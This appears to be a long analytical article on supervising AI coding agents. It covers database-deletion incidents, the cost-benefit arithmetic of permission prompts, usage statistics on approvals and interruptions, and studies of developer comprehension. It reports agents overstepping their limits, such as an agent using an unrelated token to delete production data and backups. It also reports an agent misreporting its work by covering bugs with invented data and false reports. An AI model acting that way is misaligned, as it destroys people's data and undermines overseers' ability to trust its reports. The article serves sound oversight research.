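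Replit's checkpoints now include the contents of the database, but a rollback restores them only if the user selects that option. A rollback never restores a production database, which needs a separate point-in-time restore (Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*). Excluding the database by default is probably sensible, because a developer who wants to return to earlier code rarely wants to erase newer data, such as customer orders. But a user who expects a rollback to restore everything could fail to notice that the database hasn't changed.

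### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in late April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the backups attached to it with one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

The agent had been doing a routine task when it ran into a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, to do this with and found one in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway hadn't warned the company that the token could also delete volumes.

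Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, although narrower types existed, and he concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. The request also made the backups look unavailable.

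Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies of its customers' data in case a data center fails, and these presumably made the recovery possible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

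In both cases, the first report that the data was gone was wrong. After a deletion, the developer should therefore stop the agent and ask the host about every copy it holds before rebuilding anything. Abdelwahab notes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it.

In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

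### When a permission prompt is worth its cost

Like a clarifying question, a permission prompt is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. But it prevents harm only if the person answering it notices the danger, and undo reduces the harm left to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the person catches a harmful action when asked, *L* the loss that remains after undo, and *c* the cost of asking. The prompt is worthwhile when:

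*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a prompt takes 10 seconds to answer. For *d*, take 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught. The expected saving from each prompt is then:

| Loss left after undo | Expected saving per prompt | Worth 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.24 seconds | No |
| 1,225 minutes (about 20 hours) | 10 seconds | Break-even |
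| 30,000 minutes (500 hours) | 245 seconds | Yes |

The developer lost three working days, or 24 hours, to the deletion of `prices.csv`, so a prompt before that command would have had an expected saving of about 12 seconds, just enough to justify the interruption. If the developer had committed the file first, restoring it would have taken a minute, and the prompt's expected saving would have been less than a hundredth of a second. One commit would therefore have helped more than a prompt that people usually approve anyway.

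The size of loss that makes asking worthwhile depends heavily on who answers the prompt. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action caught about 60% of the unrequested ones. At that rate, asking is worthwhile for losses of about five hours or more. Careful developers therefore have good reason to keep more prompts than careless developers, even though careless developers are more likely to need protection.

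The rule also assumes that the alternative to a prompt is no check at all. If an automated reviewer has examined the action first, a person has less to catch. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer missed only six that the tester caught. If 6/1,053 replaces 0.136 in the rule, the loss would have to exceed about 490 hours before a second check by a person was worthwhile.

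The values of *p* and *c* are assumptions, and both vary. Reading a file is far less likely to do harm than deleting a folder, so a developer should estimate *p* for each kind of action. At night, a prompt can leave the agent idle for eight hours instead of 10 seconds. Mistakenly rejecting harmless actions also increases *c*.

If people catch fewer mistakes as prompts accumulate, each unnecessary prompt lowers *d* for the prompts that matter. The rule leaves out this effect, so it overstates the benefit of asking often.

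This arithmetic is too lenient in another respect, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 hours like a certain loss of 10, even though a company that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. Lost time is also a poor measure of the harm from leaking customers' private data, since most of that harm falls on people who never had the chance to answer the approval prompt. For losses like these, it makes sense to require approval even when the arithmetic doesn't justify it, or to remove the agent's ability to perform the action.

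### Reducing the loss before a run starts

The simplest precaution is to commit before every run, including new files that git doesn't yet track. `git status` lists these, but it leaves out files that the project tells git to ignore. Ignored files often include local settings and data, so they need a separate copy. Cursor's forum also includes advice to commit before big agent sessions. A reply in the thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* describes a known bug that made the chat look reverted while the files stayed changed.

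A commit that exists only on a laptop can be lost along with the laptop's other files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone reading along to stop it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder lead to another elsewhere on the disk. Pushing the commit to a server first keeps a copy that such a deletion can't reach.

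Keeping production credentials away from the agent would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but the company thought the token it had given out could only manage domains. Developers therefore need to check what each token can do, whatever they created it for. Railway's narrower tokens can limit access to one project or to one environment within it, such as a test copy. Backups should also be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, since otherwise one request may delete both the data and the backups.

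The last habit is to test a backup by restoring it to a spare database, checking that recent records are there, and noting how long the restore took. This shows whether the backup works and gives a realistic figure for *L*. It also helps the developer recognize wrong information in an emergency. Someone who had restored a Replit database the week before would have known not to believe the agent.

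None of this helps with messages or other effects outside the developer's systems, so the remaining approval prompts are best used for actions that have such effects. In the phone-number example, the developer could have required approval for sending emails and for any change to the live database, and let everything else run without it.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Easy undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Developers notice a deleted database within minutes, but many mistakes go unnoticed for longer. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that autonomous coding lets mistakes "silently propagate into production", and that users often struggle to spot errors even when they look at the output.

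The consequences of an edit can become harder to reverse every day, even if the edit itself can still be undone. Suppose an agent changes how the web shop rounds its refunds, making each one slightly too large. If the developer notices that afternoon, a rewind fixes it in a minute. If an accountant notices six weeks later, Claude Code may have deleted its copies of the old file. Git can still restore the line, but by then the shop has sent thousands of wrong payments.

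The loss in the rule should therefore be an average over early and late discovery. If a developer has a 95% chance of noticing the mistake at once and losing one minute, and a 5% chance of noticing it late and losing 100 hours, the expected loss is about 301 minutes, 300 of which come from late discovery. That is well below the 1,225 minutes needed to justify a prompt at the assumed values. A prompt would probably help little, since someone who approves edits quickly is unlikely to spot a rounding error in one. An automated test of refund amounts would catch the error more reliably and require nobody's attention on later runs.

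When Cursor's agent edits files by running a script, the edits don't appear in the panel where developers accept or reject its changes. A reply in the thread *Agent edits made via the terminal (script/shell writes) don't appear* calls this a well-known limitation. The edits do appear in `git diff`, so developers should check it after a run, and again after a rewind to see which changes it didn't undo.

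Lemkin encountered both kinds of mistake while using Replit. Before the agent deleted his database, he had complained that it was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He discovered the deletion quickly and reversed it. The invented data could have stayed in his application much longer, because it made the program look as if it worked.

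## Do developers keep watching once they stop approving?

A developer who turns permission prompts off can still follow the agent's output and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's usage records suggest that experienced Claude Code users do this, since they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. The records can't show this directly because they capture only what people type and click. If a run needs no interruption, a developer who watches all of it leaves the same record as one who watches none of it.

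### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

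Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every step.

Most turns are too short to show whether developers keep watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. A 45-second turn is easy to watch to the end, so an interruption rate averaged over all turns is weak evidence of what developers do during the 45-minute ones.

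Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
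| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first reason for interrupting suggests that the developer was following the work. The second could equally describe a developer who came back from a meeting and found the agent stuck. None of the five reasons listed is a dangerous action, although the list isn't complete. Interruptions are therefore stronger evidence of developers steering their agents than of developers catching harmful commands.

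### Other explanations for the rise

The two trends may not come from the same sessions. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their turns without approval and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of the rest. They would still interrupt 9% of their turns overall. To show that monitoring replaces approval, Anthropic would need to compare how often the same users interrupt with approval on and off.

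Longer turns could also produce the increase. If a developer interrupts 5% of one-minute turns and gives the same attention to each minute of a two-minute turn, they will interrupt 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, of the longer ones. Skilled users seem to get more work out of each message. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt led to about five actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and about 12 when it rated them an expert. That rating reflects knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code, but the two may well be correlated. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

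The February figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have approved less and interrupted more from the start.

Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This may be a sign that people can safely give the agent more independence, as Anthropic believes, but the number of interventions depends on both how often the agent goes wrong and how often somebody notices. For example, people would interrupt 9% of turns if 10% needed correcting and they noticed nine in ten of those, or if 45% needed correcting and they noticed one in five.

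### Rare actions that nobody can reverse

The February study also examined nearly a million actions by agents other companies built on Anthropic's public API. Claude judged 0.8% of these actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Actual human involvement is probably lower, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none.

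An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful, and often the user has asked for it. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. To stop one by watching, a developer has to be looking at that moment and understand the command before it runs. The rate may be different for coding agents, since only about half of the API actions involved software engineering. Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions were real and which were part of a test.

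### Settings in mid-2026

By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is within the range from the February study. But that study counted sessions that ran without manual approval, while the August figure records only the mode in which a session started.

Some users who appear to approve each action in Manual mode had also largely stopped doing so, because someone with a broad allow-rule may see very few prompts. Anthropic says that about half of command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands in June, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

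The February pattern may not hold for people who started after auto mode became the default. Most of the experienced users in that study began with manual approval and later chose to give it up. A developer who started in September 2026 probably never had to approve routine commands, and may not have developed the "more honed instincts" that Anthropic attributes to experienced users. But approving hundreds of harmless commands may not teach anyone much about spotting trouble.

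### Objections during a turn and after it

*SWE-chat*, a Stanford dataset, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from developers who chose to publish their agent logs alongside their code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

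Only about one objection in 11 came while the agent was working. This suggests that developers were reviewing results more than monitoring runs, although they often had little time to object sooner. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within a minute and a half.

Some interruptions weren't the result of monitoring either. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all actions. These developers were probably responding to the plan, which they could do without watching the agent work.

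The pushback figure is rough. A small AI model labeled the prompts, and its pushback labels matched human labels in 79 of 100 test cases. If a similar share of all labels were wrong, and all in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The definition of pushback also includes users who changed their minds.

The 4.5% interruption rate is close to what Anthropic found for new users, and it stayed fairly stable from January to September. Individuals could still have interrupted more as they gained experience, as Anthropic found, if new users kept joining and held the average down.

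The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. *SWE-chat* seems to count only questions that Claude asks through a special tool, so it would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who counts on the agent to ask has less reason to watch.

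### When the agent writes nearly everything

*SWE-chat* also sorts sessions by who wrote the committed code. It calls a session vibe coding when the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines. The share of these sessions grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in them as in other sessions, so they hadn't stopped checking the results altogether.

| | Person wrote all the code | Both wrote code | Agent wrote nearly all |
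|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of the agent's lines that reached a commit | Not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Security findings added per 1,000 new lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Developers who left nearly all the writing to the agent kept more of its code. The researchers say they can't tell whether the code was better or the developers examined it less closely. Less scrutiny seems more likely, because the code these developers committed had nearly four times as many flagged security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves.

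That comparison has problems of its own. The findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit each finding. A third of them came from a single rule, which flags GitHub workflows that rely on version labels somebody could later change. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for human-written code, which implies that vibe coding supplied at most about 6% of the lines scanned. The human-only commits must have been much larger. If they included many lines of data or generated files, which rarely trigger security warnings, their rate would be artificially low.

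The cost figures exaggerate the difference too, because they divide the agent's cost by all committed lines, including lines the developer typed. If an agent costs $2 for every 100 lines it writes and the developer writes half of the code, the session appears to cost $1 per 100 lines, even though the agent is no cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the developer's typing time.

The dataset isn't representative of coding agent users. About 16% of sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company whose tool records the logs, and the dataset omits sessions in which the developer abandoned all the agent's work. Across all sessions, the share of agent-written lines that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the April version to 59.4% in September, while the number of repositories more than tripled. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but so may the change in participants.

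### Watching, glancing and leaving

Other studies suggest that people watch less than the rise in interruptions implies. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they delegated small tasks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed. But respondents who gave agents more independence used no more safeguards than others and tended to approve more actions without close review.

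In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent work, and 11 said they switched to other tasks. Watching sometimes helped, as when one person noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most participants found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

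Pu and colleagues also recorded what 16 people did during 56 waits (median 76 seconds). The participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of those waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. These figures don't include times when people stayed on the page but picked up their phones. However, half of the participants were making videos, with little to look at but a spinner, and they switched away much more than those building web tools.

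In a second condition, participants also had a side panel that listed choices the agent had made without instructions. The panel seems to have made watching more useful, since six people found unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. Participants spent only 13% of their waiting time in other tabs, but they rated the work as more mentally demanding, at a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 2.5.

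These findings conflict less than they appear to. A developer who only glances at the terminal every few minutes could interrupt 9% of turns and still truthfully tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor the agent. Anthropic's rate counts turns, so the heaviest users contribute most to it, while the survey counts each person once. The interviewees mostly delegated short jobs in 2025, when there was less to watch. The survey's question about safeguards also concerns settings, and a developer can watch closely without changing any.

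None of this shows that people keep watching during long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code records with GitHub activity, reports low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But its measure of involvement reflects how much time people spend typing, and it defines a turn as ending when the user next types something. A turn can become very long only if the user doesn't type, so the measure can't show whether the developer was watching.

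Jellyfish Research also calls long-running agents more productive, because the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits as ordinary ones. But those turns lasted more than an hour, while the median session lasted about a minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per hour. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and few people would watch that or gain much from watching.

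### Do auto mode users ship more code?

Anthropic claims that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but it did not explain how it got this figure or mention adjusting for other differences between users.

If heavier users were more likely to choose auto mode, that alone could produce the gap. Suppose heavy users ship six pull requests a week and light users ship three, whatever their settings. If heavy users make up two-thirds of auto mode users and one-third of other users, auto mode users average five a week and the others average four. Auto mode users then ship 25% more, even though the setting has no effect.

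There is good evidence that productive developers are quicker to take up command-line coding agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it once they had tried it.

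Murphy-Hill and colleagues then tried to separate the tools' effect from the habits of the people who adopted them. They estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools, using the adopters' earlier record and the output of engineers who never adopted them. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived three months earlier, they found no effect, as expected.

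This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's figure, but it can't rule out other causes that affected only adopters, such as a busy season for their product. In a second analysis, engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use them. A week full of coding would raise both tool use and merged pull requests, so the researchers don't treat this as proof that the tools caused the increase. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

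The 24% doesn't confirm the 25%, because Microsoft's figure is for adopting a command-line agent at all, whereas Anthropic compares permission settings among people who already have one. Developers can also raise either figure by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

Anthropic could run a better test with records it probably already has. Auto mode became the default on Team plans several weeks before it did on Enterprise plans, so if auto mode increases output, pull requests should have risen more on Team plans during those weeks. The comparison would have to include every developer on each plan, so that the result didn't depend on who chose auto mode.

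## Where developers' attention goes when agents write the code

In recent studies, developers who neither approve each action nor watch the agent closely mostly describe planning the work beforehand and reviewing it afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether this is good. Developers may be concentrating on the decisions that most need their judgment, or they may be losing the understanding of the code that they need to review it well.

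### Seven stages of supervision

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, set out to describe the whole job of supervising an agent. Most of the researchers work at KAIST, a South Korean university. They watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent. From the diagrams and the recordings, the researchers worked out seven stages:

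| Stage | What the developer does | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the signs of success, often with an agent's help | More planning, until the developer hands the plan over |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's work as it happens | Wait or Review, or a new Plan if the approach is wrong |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Monitor or Review |
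| Review | Checks the finished work against what they wanted | Teach, Manual fix or the next task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait, then Review again |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review again |
| Update assets (optional) | Saves lessons in instruction files or documentation | The next Plan |

Suppose a developer wants a web shop to let customers cancel an order within 30 minutes. The plan says the customer gets a refund and the cancel button disappears after that time. The agent asks whether customers can cancel part of an order, and the developer adds to the plan that they can't. The developer watches the agent for the first few minutes, sees it working in the right part of the code, and then answers email while waiting.

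At the first review, the tests pass, but when the developer cancels an order by hand, the refund arrives and the shop still counts the item as sold. The plan had left out stock. The developer sends the agent a message explaining this and waits again. At the second review, the stock is right but the button says "Abort order", so the developer changes the label by hand and checks the page a third time. They then add a line to the project's standing instructions saying that anything that cancels an order must also correct the stock, so that the agent will have it when they plan the next feature.

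The developer reviewed this feature three times and monitored it once. Permission prompts wouldn't have caught the stock error, because every command was harmless.

### An older account of supervising machines

Park and colleagues adapted their framework from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people supervise automated machines. His version has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In the "teach" stage, Sheridan's supervisor translated the plan into commands for the machine. An agent can work directly from a written plan, so Park and colleagues count the first instructions as planning and use "teach" only for corrections.

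They also treat waiting and review as separate stages, which Sheridan did not. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes the machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", so their supervisors probably had less chance to turn to other things. Review isn't entirely new, since the report lists discovering when the machine "fails or completes its task" as one of a supervisor's tasks. But it is usually easier to see that a robot has finished than to judge whether several hundred lines of code do what somebody wanted.

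Learning has also changed. The supervisors Sheridan described learned from experience so they could plan better. The 19 developers sometimes wrote the lesson into a file for the agent, which can help the next run even if the developer forgets the lesson.

The framework is a useful list of the work involved, but it doesn't show how long developers spend on each part. Before the participants drew their diagrams, the researchers explained Sheridan's model to them, which may have made the diagrams resemble it. People who have to think aloud on a video call also can't easily do something else, so the sessions may have included less waiting than usual.

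### What developers discuss on Reddit

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. The threads came from forums for Claude Code, Codex and experienced developers. In a sample of 30 threads, the researchers labeled 1,114 passages by stage:

| Stage | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update assets | 230 | 21% |
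| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual fix | 40 | 4% |

These are shares of discussion, not of working time, and developers are more likely to post about a clever review setup than about an afternoon spent watching a terminal. The sample also leans towards people who have thought hard about supervision, because a model selected the threads with the most passages about it.

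In the threads, some developers put more effort into the plan, with lists of files the agent must not touch or a one-line definition of "done". Others give parts of the supervision to additional agents. They delegate review most extensively, for instance by having one agent look for security problems and another for missing tests. Still others turn corrections they keep repeating into automatic checks. One developer preferred automatic scripts to written instructions because an agent can ignore an instruction once the conversation gets long.

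Several people said better plans saved them work later, and one reported agents running for days without interruption. Nobody checked these claims. Park and colleagues suggest testing whether more planning leads to fewer corrections.

### Why the Microsoft developers rarely watched

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues took place in July and August 2025 and appeared in 2026. The 17 developers described four kinds of oversight:

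- They set controls in advance, such as standing instructions and lists of things the agent may not delete. Some spent a long time on this, while others kept the default settings.
- They planned jointly with the agent. This often meant splitting a job into small pieces that they could test separately, and one developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines first.
- They occasionally monitored a run live, by reading the agent's reasoning or its log of actions.
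- They reviewed the result afterwards. This was the kind they discussed most.

Most of the developers never sought out the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway didn't always work. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little because their tasks were small. On production software, a job usually took a few dozen seconds to a minute, so the finding may not apply to the longer runs of late 2026. Some developers in the study by Park and colleagues did monitor their agents, while others said they did other work or watched YouTube.

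### Four shortcuts in review

Reviewing an agent's code was hard partly because the developers hadn't written it. One of them struggled to make a change as small as a font size. Corrections added to the work, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, and the developer then has to review everything again. One participant still read and approved every line, since colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Many of the others used shortcuts:

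| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the plan and assume that the agent followed it | The agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may leave something out, as with the stock in the web shop |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can misunderstand the request in the same way twice |
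| Skim the changes or the agent's summary | Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but a wrong time limit in otherwise normal code is easy to miss |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer is least able to recognize a mistake in exactly these cases |

One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This check helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two models can share a misconception. Another developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. This could work for a small function with a precise specification, but the tests for a whole product would also have to cover security, speed and every case the designer had in mind.

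Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code there is to read. But the interviews can't show how many mistakes each shortcut let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and had generous access to tools.

### Who makes the decisions

In June 2026, Anthropic studied usage records from about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. In an average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the web shop, setting the 30-minute limit would be a planning decision, and choosing which file to change would be an execution decision.

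Claude took more actions per prompt when users left more decisions to it. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Much of the gap between experts' 12 actions per prompt and novices' five seems to come from differences between their sessions other than expertise. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale added about 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert therefore add about 41%, compared with the 140% difference between five actions and 12.

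Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced all these classifications. It read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, credited each one to the user or to Claude, and rated the user's expertise. Anthropic compared some of the labels with automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That is a good check on the type of work but not on who made each decision. Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but both models could make the same errors. It also says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

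Even a perfect classifier would measure decisions rather than attention, so a developer who reads every line and agrees with all of it may be recorded as making no execution decisions. The percentages also give every decision equal weight, so naming a file could count as much as choosing how to store passwords. The study excludes runs launched by a script, during which people presumably make fewer decisions.

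### The case for moving attention to planning

Anthropic's results offer some support for the view that developers now spend their attention where it matters most. Sessions by users rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success only if the model rated the outcome successful and there was at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests or a commit.

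The user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. If understanding the problem matters more than being a programmer, it makes sense for developers to spend their time deciding what the software should do and let an agent write the code. Planning can also build that understanding. One developer on Reddit said a detailed plan clarified how the features should work and solved many problems before any code existed.

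However, the link between expertise and success may be partly circular. The model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly could make its user look more expert. The measure of success also stops at the end of the session, so it can't show whether anyone could repair the code six months later.

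### The case that understanding wears away

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest case for the opposite view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise automation get less practice at the skills they need to supervise it. In 1983, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more alone. Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews, in which developers described feeling distant from code they hadn't written.

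Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a similar loss across a whole team. Developers learn something about how code works by writing it, even when it is messy, but they can accept generated code without learning as much. Storey calls the resulting erosion of the team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, studied practitioners' accounts of the problem and warn that it can go unnoticed while the tests pass. A code review reveals it only if the reviewer asks about the reasoning behind the code as well as its behavior.

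This would make the shortcuts riskier over time. A developer who knows the shop well can skim a change and notice that it doesn't update the stock count. After a year of skimming, they may no longer know that the count depends on orders. But Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. The paper doesn't measure how developers' skills change after months of supervising agents.

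### Two experiments on understanding

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small piece of code by hand and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third piece. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece and asked the participants to find them.

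| | Written by hand | Written with a chat model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Using the chat model saved about ten minutes of programming on a small task and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults, but participants also missed more faults. They needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand, though this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1% to 38%.

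Participants didn't spend the saved time on extra checks. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two pieces, and ten people admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. This is evidence against the idea that attention simply moves from writing to review, although people may take more care with code they have to maintain.

The participants used a chat window and had to fit its answers into their own code. A developer who gives an agent the whole job has less contact with the code, so their understanding may fall between the second and third columns. Oertel and colleagues didn't test this.

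In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the rest had a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. Students with the agent built a better game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

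Some of those questions asked which functions or page elements the code contained, which a reviewer could look up. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the site would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from a better game. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting game, the agent group did worse.

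Students who turned on automatic acceptance of the agent's edits understood less of their code. This doesn't show that the setting caused the difference, because students who cared less about the task may have been more likely to use it.

Both experiments used small tasks and older models, and tested people soon after they finished. They are good evidence that people initially understand less of the code they delegate, but they can't show whether developers catch up later through review or fall further behind as a project grows. Anthropic's study can't show this either, because it didn't track how well people understood their code, so developers could be making better decisions now and still become worse reviewers over the next year.

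### Keeping some of the understanding

Some teams have stopped trying to understand all of their code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents? (2026)*, one developer says that when people can't understand faulty code, they give the bug to an AI and rerun the tests. This lets work continue, but it makes the team more dependent on the agent, and if the agent can't fix a bug, they may be left with code that nobody knows how to repair.

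Other developers try to keep up with the parts of the code that matter most. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed ask for less code at a time, and six spend longer studying the code they get. One developer on Reddit regularly rewrites a risky function or database migration without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". In the web shop, a developer could leave the cancel button to the agent and write the refund calculation by hand.

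## How many agents can one person supervise?

How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long the agents can work alone and how much attention they need when they stop. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this number, and management theorists have a much older rule about how many subordinates one manager can handle. Neither group had coding agents in mind, but both help explain why a fourth or fifth agent often adds less than the second.

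### How many agents developers run

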